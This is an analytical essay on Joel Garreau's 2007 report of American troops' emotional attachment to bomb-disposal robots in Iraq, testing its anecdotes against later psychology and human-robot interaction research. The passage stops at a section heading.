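# Joel Garreau's "Bots on the Ground": soldiers' emotional bonds with battlefield robots

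## What Garreau reported in May 2007

*Bots on the Ground*, by Joel Garreau, is a feature about American troops' emotional ties to the robots they worked with in Iraq and Afghanistan, published in The Washington Post on Sunday 6 May 2007. Soldiers and support staff told Garreau about robots that units had named, promoted and decorated, and about a bomb technician who carried the remains of his robot into a repair shop and asked to have it back. The robots were small tracked or wheeled vehicles with cameras, and their designers had not tried to make them charming. Writers on robotics, law and the ethics of war have drawn on these anecdotes ever since.

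Garreau was a staff writer at the Post and in 2005 had published *Radical Evolution*, a book on technologies that enhance human minds and bodies. He joined Arizona State University in 2010, according to the university's profile, *Joel Garreau*. In the article he calls the two wars "an unprecedented field study in human relationships with intelligent machines", but a newspaper feature can't be as methodical as a field study. Garreau collected stories, and the value of each as evidence depends on who told it and how close that person was to the robot.

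### Bomb disposal in Iraq and its robots

Most of the stories come from explosive ordnance disposal (EOD), the military specialty that finds and disables bombs. Its main problem in Iraq was the improvised explosive device (IED), a homemade bomb that insurgents hid by the roadside, often disguised as rubbish. The defence analyst Peter W. Singer (2009) writes in *Military Robots and the Laws of War* that before the war, EOD teams usually arrived after the fighting to clear old ammunition, and commanders did not value them much. At the height of the insurgency, a team went out on more than 600 calls in a typical tour and dealt with about two IEDs a day. The bombs caused 40 percent of American troop deaths. Singer gives nearly 2,000 IED attacks a month for the 2006 peak, while *Robots at War*, a January 2009 Brookings commentary, gives about 2,500. Insurgents were rumoured to pay $50,000 for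 a dead EOD technician.

A large IED can kill a person 50 yards away and throw fragments half a mile, so it was very important to keep the technician at a distance. In the stories Garreau heard, three models of robot did most of this work. The TALON, from the Massachusetts company Foster-Miller, weighed a little over 100 pounds and ran on two treads like a small tank, with a gripper arm and a zoom camera on a mast. Its rival, iRobot's PackBot, weighed 42 pounds, cost just under $150,000 and climbed stairs on rotating treads called flippers. A technician would drive a PackBot up to a suspected bomb, study the device through the robot's camera and take it apart with the claw. The MARCbot was much cheaper. Garreau likens it to a toy truck with a long neck and a camera on the end, and ordinary patrols used it to inspect suspicious objects without waiting for an EOD team.

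American forces had no robots on the ground when they invaded Iraq in 2003. Singer counts 150 there by the end of 2004, 2,400 by the end of 2005 and about 12,000 by the end of 2008. The Vindicator's *U.S. MILITARY Robots take on warrior roles*, a newspaper report from February 2006, gives the same figures for 2004 and 2005, but as totals for all the Army's combat robots, not only those in Iraq. The Army then expected to have 4,000 by the end of 2006. On either count, the number of robots was rising steeply when Garreau was writing, and few of the troops who handled them can have known them for more than two or three years.

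Nearly all of the machines were teleoperated, meaning a person steered them from a distance, and they could do little or nothing on their own. A PackBot could find its way back to where it had started. A later TALON model, which appears in the U.S. Army's *Saving Robots to Save Battlefield Lives*, showed its operator the slope of the ground and the position of its arm. The technician still decided whether to approach a bomb and what to do on reaching it. Several people in the anecdotes talk about a robot's courage or foresight, but any courage or foresight belonged to the person holding the controls.

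### Tilden's mine-clearing robot

Garreau opens with a robot that walked by itself. Mark Tilden, a robotics physicist who built insect-like robots at Los Alamos National Laboratory, told him about a live-fire test at the Yuma test grounds in Arizona. The robot was five feet long, modeled on a stick insect, and cleared mines by stepping on them. Each explosion blew off a leg. Each time, the robot got up, adjusted its walk to its remaining legs and carried on, until it was pulling itself along on the last one. Tilden was ecstatic, but the Army colonel in charge ordered a halt because he could not stand to watch the burned and crippled machine drag itself forward. He objected that the test was inhumane. Garreau prints "inhumane" without quotation marks, so it may not be the colonel's exact word, and the article gives neither the colonel's name nor the date of the test.

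The test must have taken place fairly early. Tilden left Los Alamos in 2001 for the Hong Kong toy company WowWee, where he created the walking toy Robosapien, according to The Engineer's *Toy story*. Garreau's description of him as a Los Alamos physicist was therefore about six years out of date. If the test dates from Tilden's time at the laboratory, it took place before American troops entered Iraq.

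Documents from the 1990s support much of the background. In *Biomorphic Robots as a Persistent Means for Removing Explosive Mines* (1995), Tilden proposed this kind of machine to a symposium at the Naval Postgraduate School. He started from the same thought as Garreau's opening sentence, that the only sure way to find a mine is to step on it. He reasoned that a walking robot puts more than twice its weight on a leg at each forward step, so a 40-pound machine would press down with over 80 pounds, enough to set off a standard mine. Thin steel legs would give the blast little to push against. The controller was an analog circuit of about a dozen transistors with no program. The walking rhythm came from the interaction between the circuit and the legs, so a robot could lose limbs and still find a way to move.

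Tilden expected each explosion to have one of four results: the robot's leg would flex and the robot would walk on; it would flip over and continue on its knees; it would lose a bit of leg and carry on; or it would shatter. He could accept the last only if a robot cost less to make than an average mine, which he priced at $27. His remark that such robots were not intelligent enough to understand that they were in a minefield, or to wish they were somewhere else, would have been a fair answer to the colonel.

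*Minesweeping robots apply to the US Army* (Arthur, 1996), published in The Independent, reported that by March 1996 Tilden was negotiating a contract to clear unexploded munitions from an Army testing range and devising a five-foot-high walking machine to set off mines. A July 1998 note in Tilden's *The Design of "Living" Biomech Machines* (1997) lists the Yuma range among the sources of interest and funding for his work.

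Records of the test itself are harder to find. The one official report to have surfaced on Tilden's robots at Yuma, *Autonomous Biomorphic Robots as Platforms for Sensors* (1996), by Tilden, Hasslacher and colleagues, describes a much more modest trial. The team had six robots, typically about 20 centimetres long, walk on concrete, sand, gravel and stony desert soil, where the temperature near the ground reached 125 to 150 degrees Fahrenheit. The solar cells failed in the heat, and the simpler robots dug themselves into the sand or caught their feet between rocks. The trial did not involve mines, explosions or a five-foot walker, and the team mentioned a mine detonator that could survive several blasts only as something an engineer might design. A bigger test may have followed. In Discover's *Biobots* (September 2000), Tilden said that he had built de-mining robots and that they did not sell,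 but he did not mention a colonel.

The colonel's reaction is quite believable. *Redefining Robots*, Paul Trachtman's (2000) profile of Tilden for Smithsonian magazine, describes Tilden bending two legs of a small walking robot out of shape and putting it down again. The robot kept dragging itself forward, and Trachtman found the sight painful, like watching a grasshopper that a child had tortured. Tilden was pleased on that occasion too. He had told Arthur in 1996 that a minesweeping robot must not look cute, because people would grow attached to it and refuse to send it out. Either he had already seen a reaction like the colonel's by then, or he had reached this conclusion before he had the story to illustrate it.

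The machine is plausible, the test range is real and other people have shared the colonel's response, but Tilden is the only source for the event itself. Even if every detail is right, the story is about pity. The colonel had not served with the robot or relied on it and, as far as we know from the article, had not named it. The troops in the rest of the article had done at least some of those things.

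### Two operators and their robots

Only two people in the article talk about a ground robot that their own unit used. The first is Sgt. Michael Maxson of the 737th Ordnance Company, a bomb-disposal unit. The company's favourite robot was a TALON, which the troops called "Sgt. Talon". They promoted it to staff sergeant and awarded it three "purple hearts", after the American medal for troops wounded or killed by the enemy. Garreau puts the decoration in quotation marks, and nothing in the article suggests that the Army was officially involved.

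Maxson said the unit was loyal to Sgt. Talon because the robot always got the job done and had kept working after a couple of bombs went off in front of it. "Every time he was working, nothing bad ever happened," he said, evidently meaning nothing bad to the people. Once Sgt. Talon broke down during a mission, and the team sent in another robot, which a bomb blew to pieces. "It's like he shut down because he knew something bad would happen," Maxson said. A TALON had no means of knowing that, and Maxson's "it's like" suggests he was aware of this. The remark sounds more like the way people talk about a lucky charm than a belief about what was going on inside the machine.

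The second operator is Sgt. Orlando Nieves, an EOD technician from Brooklyn. His team had a robot called Frankenstein, which had been through a couple of explosions and was made of pieces from other robots. The troops made it a private first class and gave it an EOD badge, which technicians themselves covet. Nieves told Garreau that this was a big deal, that the robot was part of the team, and that "he did feel like family". The team's affection was for Frankenstein's name and history of service, and it survived the replacement of many parts.

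Maxson and Nieves are the best witnesses in the article because they describe their own conduct and feelings, and their accounts agree closely even though they come from different teams. But they are only two people, and thousands of robots were in service at the time. Garreau does not say how many operators he spoke to or how he found them, and he quotes nobody who thought of the robot as only a piece of equipment. Interviews like these can show that some EOD teams treated a robot as a comrade, at least in how they talked and in the honours they gave. Finding out how common this was requires more systematic interviewing, such as the researcher Julie Carpenter later did with EOD personnel.

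### What the repair staff saw

The best-known scene in the article comes from Ted Bogosh, who as a Marine master sergeant had run the robot repair shop at Camp Victory, near Baghdad. An EOD technician walked in with a small box holding the remains of a robot he had named Scooby-Doo. The largest piece left was the camera head, about three inches by three by four, with the robot's record of missions painted on its side. The technician was visibly upset. Bogosh said the man did not want a new robot and insisted on having Scooby-Doo back.

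Garreau heard this from Bogosh. He doesn't name the technician, include the man's own explanation, or say what the shop did for him. Asking a mechanic to restore a particular robot was an ordinary request. Repair shops in Iraq routinely put broken robots back together, as the existence of Frankenstein shows, and Singer reports that Foster-Miller alone was repairing about a hundred damaged machines a month. In this case hardly anything was left to restore, and the technician's distress and refusal of a replacement make the scene a story of grief.

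Bogosh, who had watched many operators, compared the robot to a pet dog that attacks the bombs, comes back and attacks again. He thought operators quickly came to identify with it because they counted on it so much. He said each machine had its quirks, and one might come into the shop doing a little dance or a karate chop instead of what its operator wanted. He spoke of these faults as signs of character. He remembered operators whose robot lost its tracks during a mission. They stuck the tracks back on with duct tape, finished the job and brought the robot home to what Garreau calls a hero's welcome.

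Bogosh also told the fishing story. Near the Tigris, operators would put a rod in the robot's claw and retreat to the shade while the robot stood in the sun. "Not sure if we ever caught one or not," he said, and the "we" suggests that he had been there himself. The fishing was at least as much a joke as a sign of fellowship, since operators who thought of the robot only as a comrade presumably wouldn't have left it in the sun.

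Paul Varian, a former Army chief warrant officer, had served three tours in Iraq with the Robotic Systems Joint Project Office. According to the Honolulu Advertiser in April 2007, this was an Army and Marine Corps office for ground robots, based at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama. Varian told Garreau that soldiers commonly cut a picture of a woman out of a magazine, taped it to the robot's antenna and gave the robot a name such as "Cheryl". They also took many photographs. One man who had married just before he deployed wanted his wife to see the PackBot that was his constant companion. A National Guard unit grew so fond of a battered development model that Varian's office let them keep it, and the robot ended up in a place of honour in the unit's museum.

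Varian described the system that the repair shop had to keep running as "not just the machine, but the human." EOD technicians do not like to show weakness, he said, so the shop looked after them without making much of it. While mechanics worked on the robot, the staff brought the operator in out of the heat, gave him cold drinks and a satellite phone to call his family, and showed him where to find a good shower, the base store and the dining hall.

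He also explained that operators took this care because the bomb that had destroyed the robot could have killed them. This makes the story of Scooby-Doo harder to interpret, because a technician who brings in a box of fragments may be mourning the machine or badly shaken by his own narrow escape. Probably he often feels some of both, and an onlooker at the counter would find it hard to tell which. Bogosh and Varian saw far more operators than any single team did, so they are good witnesses to habits such as naming and photographing robots. They were less able to judge what the operators felt, especially as they met many of them just after an explosion.

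The loss of a robot could also come as a relief. *Robots at War*, the Brookings commentary, describes a Navy chief petty officer whose team lost a PackBot to an IED. He wrote home about its bravery and his sorrow at losing it, but added that when a robot dies, at least a commander doesn't have to write to its mother.

Garreau's article describes an upset technician, a painted battle record and a museum piece, but nobody in it buries a robot, holds a funeral for one or fires a salute.

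### Drone pilots, medals and the robot at home

Garreau also reports that the Army had announced the month before that operators of unmanned aircraft could earn the Distinguished Flying Cross, a decoration for heroism or extraordinary achievement in flight. He asks where the robot ends and the human begins, and describes how Greg Harbin, an Air Force pilot, reached under his desk chair for an ejection lever while crash-landing a distant Predator drone. Tom Ehrhard, a retired Air Force colonel, said that a society that asks people to risk their lives makes the sacrifice heroic, with uniforms, great burials and medals. He worried about what would happen to that respect once robots took over the danger.

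In the last part of the article, Garreau claims that civilians will soon face the same questions as soldiers, and he supports this with forecasts. Bill Gates had just compared the robot industry to the early days of the personal computer in a Scientific American article, "A Robot in Every Home". The number of personal robots worldwide was expected to grow from 2 million in 2004 to 7 million by 2008. South Korea's information ministry hoped to put a robot in every home within six years, and Joseph Dyer, a retired admiral who ran iRobot's government and industrial division, thought that the androids of the film *I, Robot* would arrive in about 2030. Garreau closes with a television commercial for the car-hire company Avis, in which a driver tells his navigation system that he loves it. The commercial is weak evidence compared with Maxson or Nieves, because the driver is an actor reading a script.

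South Korea did not have a robot in every home by 2013, and the household robots that sold in large numbers were mostly vacuum cleaners like iRobot's Roomba. Dyer's date is still a few years away.

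## Why soldiers bond with machines not built to be liked

Garreau finds it remarkable that troops bonded with these robots even though designers had not given the robots emotional cues. Toy makers include such cues on purpose, and he mentions the Tamagotchi and the Furby, digital pets that children grew strongly attached to. He also reports that Sherry Turkle of MIT had heard children describe intelligent machines as "sort of alive".

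The camera on the mast of a MARCbot or similar scout robot looks a good deal like a head on a neck, and soldiers called these robots "Johnny Five", after the intelligent robot in the *Short Circuit* films. Ehrhard, the retired Air Force colonel, wanted military robots to look more alive. He had long argued for painting a mouth and eyes on the Global Hawk, a surveillance drone the size of a Learjet, which he thought looked like a blind mole. But a vague resemblance to a head can hardly explain why a man would carry a box of his robot's fragments into a repair shop and refuse a new one. Other possible causes are how the robots moved, the dangerous work they did, the history each one built up, and the operator's control over them.

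### Movement that looks alive

Rodney Brooks, who directed MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and had co-founded iRobot, explained the bond by how robots move. He told Garreau that people have evolved to recognise instantly when something is "animate", meaning that it behaves as if it were alive. His example was Kismet, a robot Cynthia Breazeal had built at MIT, whose cartoonish eyes, ears, eyebrows and lips moved to form expressions. Graduate students working at night sometimes put up a curtain between themselves and Kismet because they could not concentrate while it seemed to gaze around and stare at them. They knew as much about robots as anyone, so their reaction can't have come from misunderstanding what the machine was.

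However, Kismet is an odd model for a bomb-disposal robot such as the TALON, which had no equipment for social expression. Breazeal and Scassellati, in *How to build robots that make friends and influence people*, describe Kismet as exploiting people's social tendencies, using movement and facial expressions to convince them that it has beliefs, desires and intentions.

A much older experiment offers better evidence of how people respond to a faceless machine. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap like a door. Of 34 women told only to write down what happened, 33 described the actions of living beings. Most saw people, two saw birds, and 19 told a connected story. The remaining student described the film in geometric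 terms but called the large triangle "he" near the end.

Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as people. All but one described the large triangle as aggressive or something similar, and half thought two men were fighting over a woman. Heider and Simmel traced such judgements to how the triangles moved. The large one strikes more often, drives the small one backwards and keeps hitting it after it stops moving. A third group of 44 watched the film in reverse. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more.

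Marañes, Gutierrez and Serrano (2024), in *Revisiting the Heider and Simmel experiment for social meaning attribution*, recreated the film for an ordinary screen and a virtual-reality headset, and the original experiment's main findings held in both. On a second viewing, when the researchers encouraged people to think of the shapes as human, the headset group used more emotional language than the screen group.

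*Shared and Individual Tuning Curves for Social Perception* lists the usual signs of animacy as movement that seems to start by itself, heads for a goal and adjusts to the surroundings. Tilden's mine-clearing robot had all three. People also perceive animacy quickly, even in a machine they don't know, which fits the reaction of a colonel who had no history with the robot. Animacy explains the troops' bonds in Iraq less well. One TALON moves much like another, so movement can't explain why a unit would be loyal to Sgt. Talon in particular.

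A recent study comes close to recreating what the colonel saw. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 201 people recruited online to watch one of three videos, each about 35 seconds long. In one, a person breaks the legs of a six-legged "spider" robot one by one. In another, people kick and push a two-legged robot so that it keeps falling over. In the third, people hit, shove and taunt a robot made by Unitree. Software analyzed the viewers' facial expressions through their webcams, and afterwards the viewers rated their feelings and answered open questions.

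The spider, which viewers rated the least humanlike, drew the least anger, with an average score of 3.0, against 4.2 for the two-legged robot and 4.1 for the Unitree. It also drew the least guilt, and the software detected almost no anger on its viewers' faces. Many of these viewers assessed the video as engineers might. One called it excellent training in how a robot can work despite damage, which is more or less what Tilden thought at Yuma. Others felt sorry for the robot, as the colonel had, and were a little embarrassed about it. "I did irrationally feel bad for it," one wrote. Yang and colleagues report that only the spider's viewers felt a need to justify their sympathy in this way.

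They conclude that a humanlike form is the main reason people want to protect a robot. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with the same design, adds that people's moral outlook shapes how they reason about the matter, while the robot's humanness determines whether they extend it any moral consideration at all. The comparison is imperfect because each robot suffered a different kind of abuse, so shape was not the only thing that varied. The 2025 paper also describes the Unitree robot inconsistently, as a humanoid in one place and as a four-legged, animal-like machine in another. But if the conclusion is even roughly right, a small tracked vehicle with a gripper should get very little sympathy from strangers. The troops knew their robots, and the other explanations all start from that familiarity.

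### Trusting a robot with your life

Garreau thought the bonds were most impressive where people credited a robot with saving their lives. Maxson's comment on Sgt. Talon's breakdown illustrates how that credit can grow. The bomb explains why the team lost the replacement robot, since it would presumably have destroyed any robot in that position, so only the timing of Sgt. Talon's breakdown is left to explain.

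Chance can explain that. Suppose, for illustration, that a team's robot breaks down on one call in 50, and that a bomb destroys whatever robot is present on one call in 50. Over the 600 calls that Singer gives for a typical tour, a team would have about a one in five chance of both happening on the same call at least once. Many teams would then have a story like Maxson's, while nobody would tell a reporter about a robot that broke down when no bomb went off.

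The coincidence looks intentional because Sgt. Talon survived by breaking down. A person who already thinks of the robot as "he", and as someone who always gets the job done, will look for a reason why he stopped, and foreknowledge of the bomb would be a very good one. Heider and Simmel's viewers similarly made a story out of separate events by finding persons to cause them. Selection probably also contributed to Maxson's other remark, that nothing bad happened when Sgt. Talon was working. If a technician had died while Sgt. Talon was on the job, the unit would have been less likely to make the robot its favourite.

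Soldiers who rely on a robot in this way become loyal and grateful to it, and prefer it to one that hasn't proved itself. This explanation fits Sgt. Talon very well. It also fits Scooby-Doo, because each mission on its long list spared a person from walking up to the bomb. It doesn't fit the colonel at Yuma, who as far as we know had never relied on the walking robot.

Dangerous work alone does not make people care about a robot, and it can make them care less. In *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) asked a final sample of 519 people to imagine robots physically and mentally indistinguishable from humans. Some participants also read that the robots worked in radioactive mines until the damage killed them. On a 100-point scale, moral concern for the robots averaged 35 in this group, compared with 51 among people who read nothing about the robots' work and 49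 among people who read that the robots eventually wore out and died. The mine group also rated the robots as less able to understand harm. De Freitas and colleagues argue that we play down a robot's mind so that we can feel comfortable about using it up.

That result seriously challenges any simple claim that sacrifice earns affection. But the participants were reading about imaginary robots that had done nothing for them, while an EOD technician may have watched his robot take a blast that could have killed him. Moral concern is also different from affection. Maxson's unit gave Sgt. Talon Purple Hearts but kept sending it out to bombs. Researchers can't reproduce the danger of bomb disposal in a laboratory, so the evidence that reliance creates these bonds comes mainly from what operators have said.

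### One robot among thousands

Robots of the same model were much alike when they left the factory. Damage, repairs, names and painted mission records later set them apart. Some of these differences mattered for practical reasons. Operators got used to the quirks that Bogosh described, so a man who asked for his old robot back was partly asking for a machine he knew how to handle. But Scooby-Doo's operator could also lose the robot's history, which a new PackBot or TALON would not have had.

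In an experiment at MIT, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015, *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*) tested whether a backstory changes how people treat a robot. They asked 101 people to watch a Hexbug Nano, a small insect-like toy robot, and then hit it with a mallet. The toy moved for some participants and lay still for others. Some read that it was called Frank, that his favourite colour was red and that he had been excited since playing with other bugs. Others read about an "object" that had been around the lab for a few months, had got out of the building the week before and had behaved oddly ever since. The rest read nothing. The researchers timed how long each person hesitated before striking.

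People who had read no story hesitated for 3.5 seconds on average. Those who had read about Frank hesitated for 5.4 seconds, and those who had read about the nameless object for 6.1. The two stories did not differ significantly, so a record of experience seems to have worked about as well as a name and a personality. Each story's effect only just reached statistical significance, on a one-tailed test. The effect was much stronger when the toy lay still, at 6.5 seconds with a story and 2.6 without. People who scored high on a standard measure of compassion for others also hesitated longer, which suggests that at least some of the delay came from empathy.

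Other factors may explain the rest of the soldiers' attachment. Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, asked 65 people to strike Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall, after they had spent about ten minutes with it. All but three stood up to do it, and the experimenter stopped them as soon as they did. When interviewed about what they had been thinking, 25 people mentioned the robot's cost, 30 had been taking in the instruction, and 18 had been thinking about the mallet. Some suspected a joke or a test of obedience.

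The interviews also show that people can talk about a robot as if it were alive without feeling attached to it, a distinction Garreau tends not to make. Thirty-three of the 65 interviewees spoke of Pepper as a social presence or as having a gender, emotions or the ability to feel pain, but only 16 felt any connection with it. Calling a robot "he" or giving it a woman's name is therefore weak evidence that a soldier was attached to it.

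Other research on stories gives mixed results. In *Robot Vulnerability and the Elicitation of User Empathy*, Frederiksen, Fischer and Matarić (2024) had 220 people follow a robot that got steadily worse at a shopping task. They were more willing to help when the robot told a sad story than when it told a funny or neutral one. But *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) reports that the way researchers framed a robot changed how much of a mind people saw in it only in virtual settings, not in the real world.

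In all these experiments the researchers wrote the robot's story, and the participants had known the robot for a few minutes at most. The troops in Iraq wrote the story themselves over months of work. A name may have strengthened their affection, but they may also have chosen the name because they were already fond of the robot, and we can't tell from the experiments which came first. Time probably mattered as well. Collins, Murad and Manji (2025), in *Sound effects have only minor contribution to perceptions of anthropomorphism and animacy*, cite research suggesting that the longer people interact with an object, the more likely they are to ascribe human traits to it and become attached.

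### The robot as part of the operator

Greg Harbin's story points to a different kind of bond, in which the operator reacts as if he were aboard the machine. Harbin, then a 32-year-old Air Force captain, was at a desk in Hungary, flying one of the first Predator drones over the Bosnian city of Mostar to look for snipers. The engine failed and the aircraft began to spiral down. Through the nose camera he could see a school in the cross hairs. With 15 minutes of battery power, he pulled the Predator out of its spiral and found an airstrip run by French forces, where he deliberately crash-landed to avoid hitting their transport planes. As the ground rushed towards him on the screen, he fumbled at the bottom of his desk chair for the lever that would eject him.

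Garreau takes this as a sign of how tightly Harbin had bonded with the aircraft, but it may have been habit. Harbin had trained as a fighter pilot, and fighter pilots learn to reach for the lever when a landing goes wrong. Still, the habit could only take over because he felt for a moment that he was in the aircraft. Psychologists call this self-extension, which means experiencing a tool or machine as part of one's own body or self.

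Victoria Groom, Leila Takayama and colleagues tested self-extension in an experiment published in 2009 as *I Am My Robot*. They had 56 people build a small Lego robot, shaped like either a person or a car. Each participant then played a game with either the robot they had built or one they believed somebody else had built. People extended their sense of self further into the car than into the humanoid, and further into a robot they had built themselves. They also preferred the personality of the car and of the robot they had built.

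The study was small, with about 14 people in each group, but its results fit the robots used in Iraq fairly well. The TALON and PackBot were vehicles, and operators sometimes repaired them themselves, as the team with the duct tape did. Groom took the subject further in a Stanford dissertation, *Self extension into robots*, which tested five possible causes of self-extension and argued that some tasks call for more of it and others for less. Bomb disposal might call for both, because an operator who feels the gripper as his own hand may work more precisely but may also be more reluctant to risk it.

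Self-extension explains why damage to a robot could feel personal, but it fits badly with how the troops talked. Nieves said Frankenstein felt like family, and Bogosh compared a robot to a pet dog. People don't usually talk about parts of themselves that way. Maxson's story fits even less well, because he imagined Sgt. Talon knowing something the team didn't.

### Does the robot have to seem autonomous?

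Brooks's explanation works best for Tilden's robot, which walked by itself, but most of the article is about robots that moved only when an operator moved them. *Perspectives on agency* (Takayama, 2011) distinguishes how a machine seems in the moment from what we believe about it on reflection. In the moment, a robotic vacuum cleaner roaming the house can seem to be an agent, while a robot you drive yourself can seem more like part of you. If that is right, a TALON's operator should be the person least likely to see it as alive.

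The animacy account could still be partly right, for two reasons. First, not everyone on a team controls the robot. Someone standing next to the operator sees it roll up to a bomb, stop and reach out with its arm, which looks purposeful even to a person who knows about the radio link. Second, the robots did not always do what their operators wanted. A robot that does a little dance or a karate chop when its operator wants something else is, for a moment, moving by itself. Sgt. Talon's breakdown was also a failure to follow commands, and it led Maxson to talk as if the robot had a mind.

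People can probably bond with a machine that doesn't move by itself. In the experiment by Darling and colleagues, movement made no significant difference to how long people hesitated, and they hesitated longest, on average, over a toy that lay still and had a story. Participants may have disliked the way the toy scuttled, or found its simple movements disappointing after reading about it, so the experiment doesn't prove that movement is irrelevant. But people also name their cars, as Garreau points out, and owners can love cars that don't drive themselves.

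Brooks wondered whether engineers should build robots that adapt to particular soldiers, as an Australian sheepdog does to its owner, and recognise them by their gestures and walk. A team would have much better reason to treat such a robot as a companion. Maxson's team treated theirs as one even though it could not tell them apart. Garreau doesn't say whether Maxson himself was driving when Sgt. Talon broke down, though it would help to know.

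## How well later research supports the anecdotes

The examples of Maxson and Nieves are enough to show that some bomb-disposal teams treated a robot as a comrade. There is fairly good evidence that many teams did so, thinner evidence that what they felt amounted to a bond, and very thin evidence that it ever changed what they did in the field.

### What 23 EOD personnel said

For her University of Washington dissertation, *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 EOD personnel about the robots they used every day. Press stories such as Garreau's had helped her frame the subject. She recruited participants in 2011, mostly through referrals from other participants but also through Facebook, LinkedIn and fliers. The 22 men and one woman were aged 22 to 49 and had served for an average of 13 years. Fifteen of the participants served in the Army. Each completed a questionnaire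 and then an interview of about 40 minutes, nine in person and 14 over Skype. Carpenter asked 12 set questions and followed up on promising answers. She and a colleague coded the transcripts separately and compared their readings, and two serving EOD members checked the findings.

When Carpenter asked what a robot was, all 23 used a word such as "tool", "device" or "machine". Many then described their own robot as more than that. Brady, an Army sergeant (the names are pseudonyms), had a TALON called Elly and coaxed her with "C'mon honey" while the robot took a bomb apart. Wade called his robot Fido because he looked after it like a dog. Connor's team named every robot they had. Towards the end of their tour they slept in their truck five or six nights a week, with the robot in the centre aisle, and the junior man named it Danielle so that he would have "a woman to cuddle with at night". The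 team chose names by vote, and after a bomb destroyed Danielle they needed a new robot and a new name.

These stories closely resemble the ones Garreau heard from Varian and Bogosh. Carpenter collected them four years later using a consistent method, so they support Garreau's claim that troops named their robots and talked to or about them with affection. But not every team did. Jed, a Navy senior chief petty officer, had served with a young team that liked pranks and named some of its robots, and with an older team in which the idea of naming them never came up.

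Unlike the ground-robot operators in Garreau's article, Carpenter's interviewees also talked about robots as extensions of themselves. David, a 22-year-old sergeant, called the robot "just an extension of my hands". Simon, a Marine, said half-jokingly that you could tell an operator's attitudes from how his robot worked. Jed's ideal robot was a remote-controlled copy of his own body. The idea that EOD operators see robots as extensions of themselves therefore has better support than Garreau's anecdotes suggest, although the same person could talk about a robot as part of himself and then as somebody else.

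Operators had mixed feelings about losing a robot. Jed said he was angry that somebody had blown it up, and aware that he was now a step closer to having to get out of the truck himself. He was glad that the bomb had hit the robot and not the team, but a little melancholy that the robot had "given its life", and he ended with "Poor little fella." Ben, an Air Force staff sergeant, said robots became almost like team members, but that losing one was nowhere near as bad as seeing a friend wounded. Brady did not think he would miss a particular robot, because his team had spares, but after four months with the same machine, having to learn another's quirks would bother him. In the findings Carpenter reports, none of the 23 interviewees describes refusing a replacement as Scooby-Doo's operator did.

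Several people were more annoyed with their robots than fond of them. Aaron, an Army sergeant, said that if his team felt anything towards the robot, it was "anger and frustration". The radio link kept failing, and sometimes a robot heading for a bomb would start spinning in circles for no reason he could find. Carpenter calls this mixture of attitudes the "Robot Accommodation Dilemma". Operators know that the robot is a machine, rely on it, doubt its reliability and still sometimes treat it like a creature. They spoke of trust, brotherhood and family when describing human colleagues, but seldom when describing robots. Nieves, who told Garreau that Frankenstein felt like family, may have been unusual.

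The study is limited because its participants were volunteers, many of them recruited through one another, and Carpenter could not watch them at work. She reports themes rather than counts, so we can't tell how many of the 23 named a robot, and she warns against generalising to all EOD personnel. People with a good robot story may have been keener to take part, which would make attachment look more common than it is. But the interviewees also prided themselves on putting their emotions aside during a mission, so they may have played down their grief for a machine.

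A larger survey gives less support for strong attachment. Carpenter reports that Kolb (2012) used a web questionnaire, completed by 746 soldiers, to compare soldiers' bonds with robots and with other people. Kolb concluded that the results did not establish emotional attachment to robots, though the stress of combat might help a bond begin to form. Together, the two studies suggest that naming robots and affectionate talk were familiar habits, but that grief as strong as that in the Scooby-Doo story was much rarer.

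### Jokes, medals and robots that teams hated

Garreau's soldiers talked about their favourite robots, but the anthropologist Roberto González also heard about one that its team loathed (*Requiem for a War Robot*, 2022). A Marine who had served in Iraq told him that it accelerated for no reason, steered unpredictably and often drove itself into a ditch next to a suspected IED. The team eventually drove it over a bomb's pressure plate on purpose and "blew the stupid bastard to pieces". Another Marine described the opposite case, a "Johnny 5" that had survived so many bombs that the unit "tattooed" it with marker pens. When a bomb finally destroyed it, each member supposedly took home a decorated piece, though the Marine introduced that part with "Story has it".

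The team that hated its robot also called it "him" and gave it a personality, so anthropomorphism can accompany dislike as well as affection. González points out that throughout the twentieth century, soldiers of several countries talked about tanks, aircraft and ships as if they were people.

Promotions and medals are similarly hard to interpret because they were at least partly jokes. Carpenter found that when interviewees gave a robot something like the status of a teammate, they always did so with some humour. Connor said that his team named robots to be funny and keep up morale. Ben told her about a friend in Iraq whose robot was destroyed by an IED while he was operating it. The next day, a sign outside had the friend's name on it and the words "Why did you kill me? Why?" The sign made fun of the operator, and the joke would have worked whether or not anyone was fond of the robot.

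Humour doesn't rule out real feeling, though. Jed said teams came back from a mission, reviewed what had happened and what they could have done better, and then began to laugh about it. They joked about things that had frightened them, so they could well have joked about a loss that upset them.

The honours also followed an older military custom. Carpenter quotes a letter in which a Marine in the Second World War told a family that Tubby, the dog they had lent to the military, had died in service. The Marines had buried him in their cemetery under a cross with his name and his rank of corporal. Maxson's unit likewise gave a TALON a rank, promoting it to staff sergeant. The Army also encouraged the comparison between robots and teammates. In a 2010 recruitment video that Carpenter describes, a sergeant introduces a TALON as the "fourth member" of his three-man team. A ceremony such as a promotion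 is good evidence of a team's spirit, but it doesn't show how much any one member cared about the robot.

The most elaborate ceremony is also the hardest to confirm. González opens with the burial of Boomer, a MARCbot, at Camp Taji, north of Baghdad, which included a bugler, a 21-gun salute, a Bronze Star and a Purple Heart. Audra Schroeder, writing for the Daily Dot about the response to Carpenter's study, quotes a Reddit user who gives nearly the same details. That user credited the funeral to "some of the grunts I worked with", so the account is anonymous and probably second-hand. González dates the medals to 2013, but American forces had left Iraq by the end of 2011, so 2013 is more likely the year of the Reddit discussion. The story may still be partly true. Singer already mentions a military funeral for a robot in Live Science's *Real Soldiers Love Their Robot Brethren*, which appeared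 around the time of his 2009 book *Wired for War*.

### Whether it was a bond

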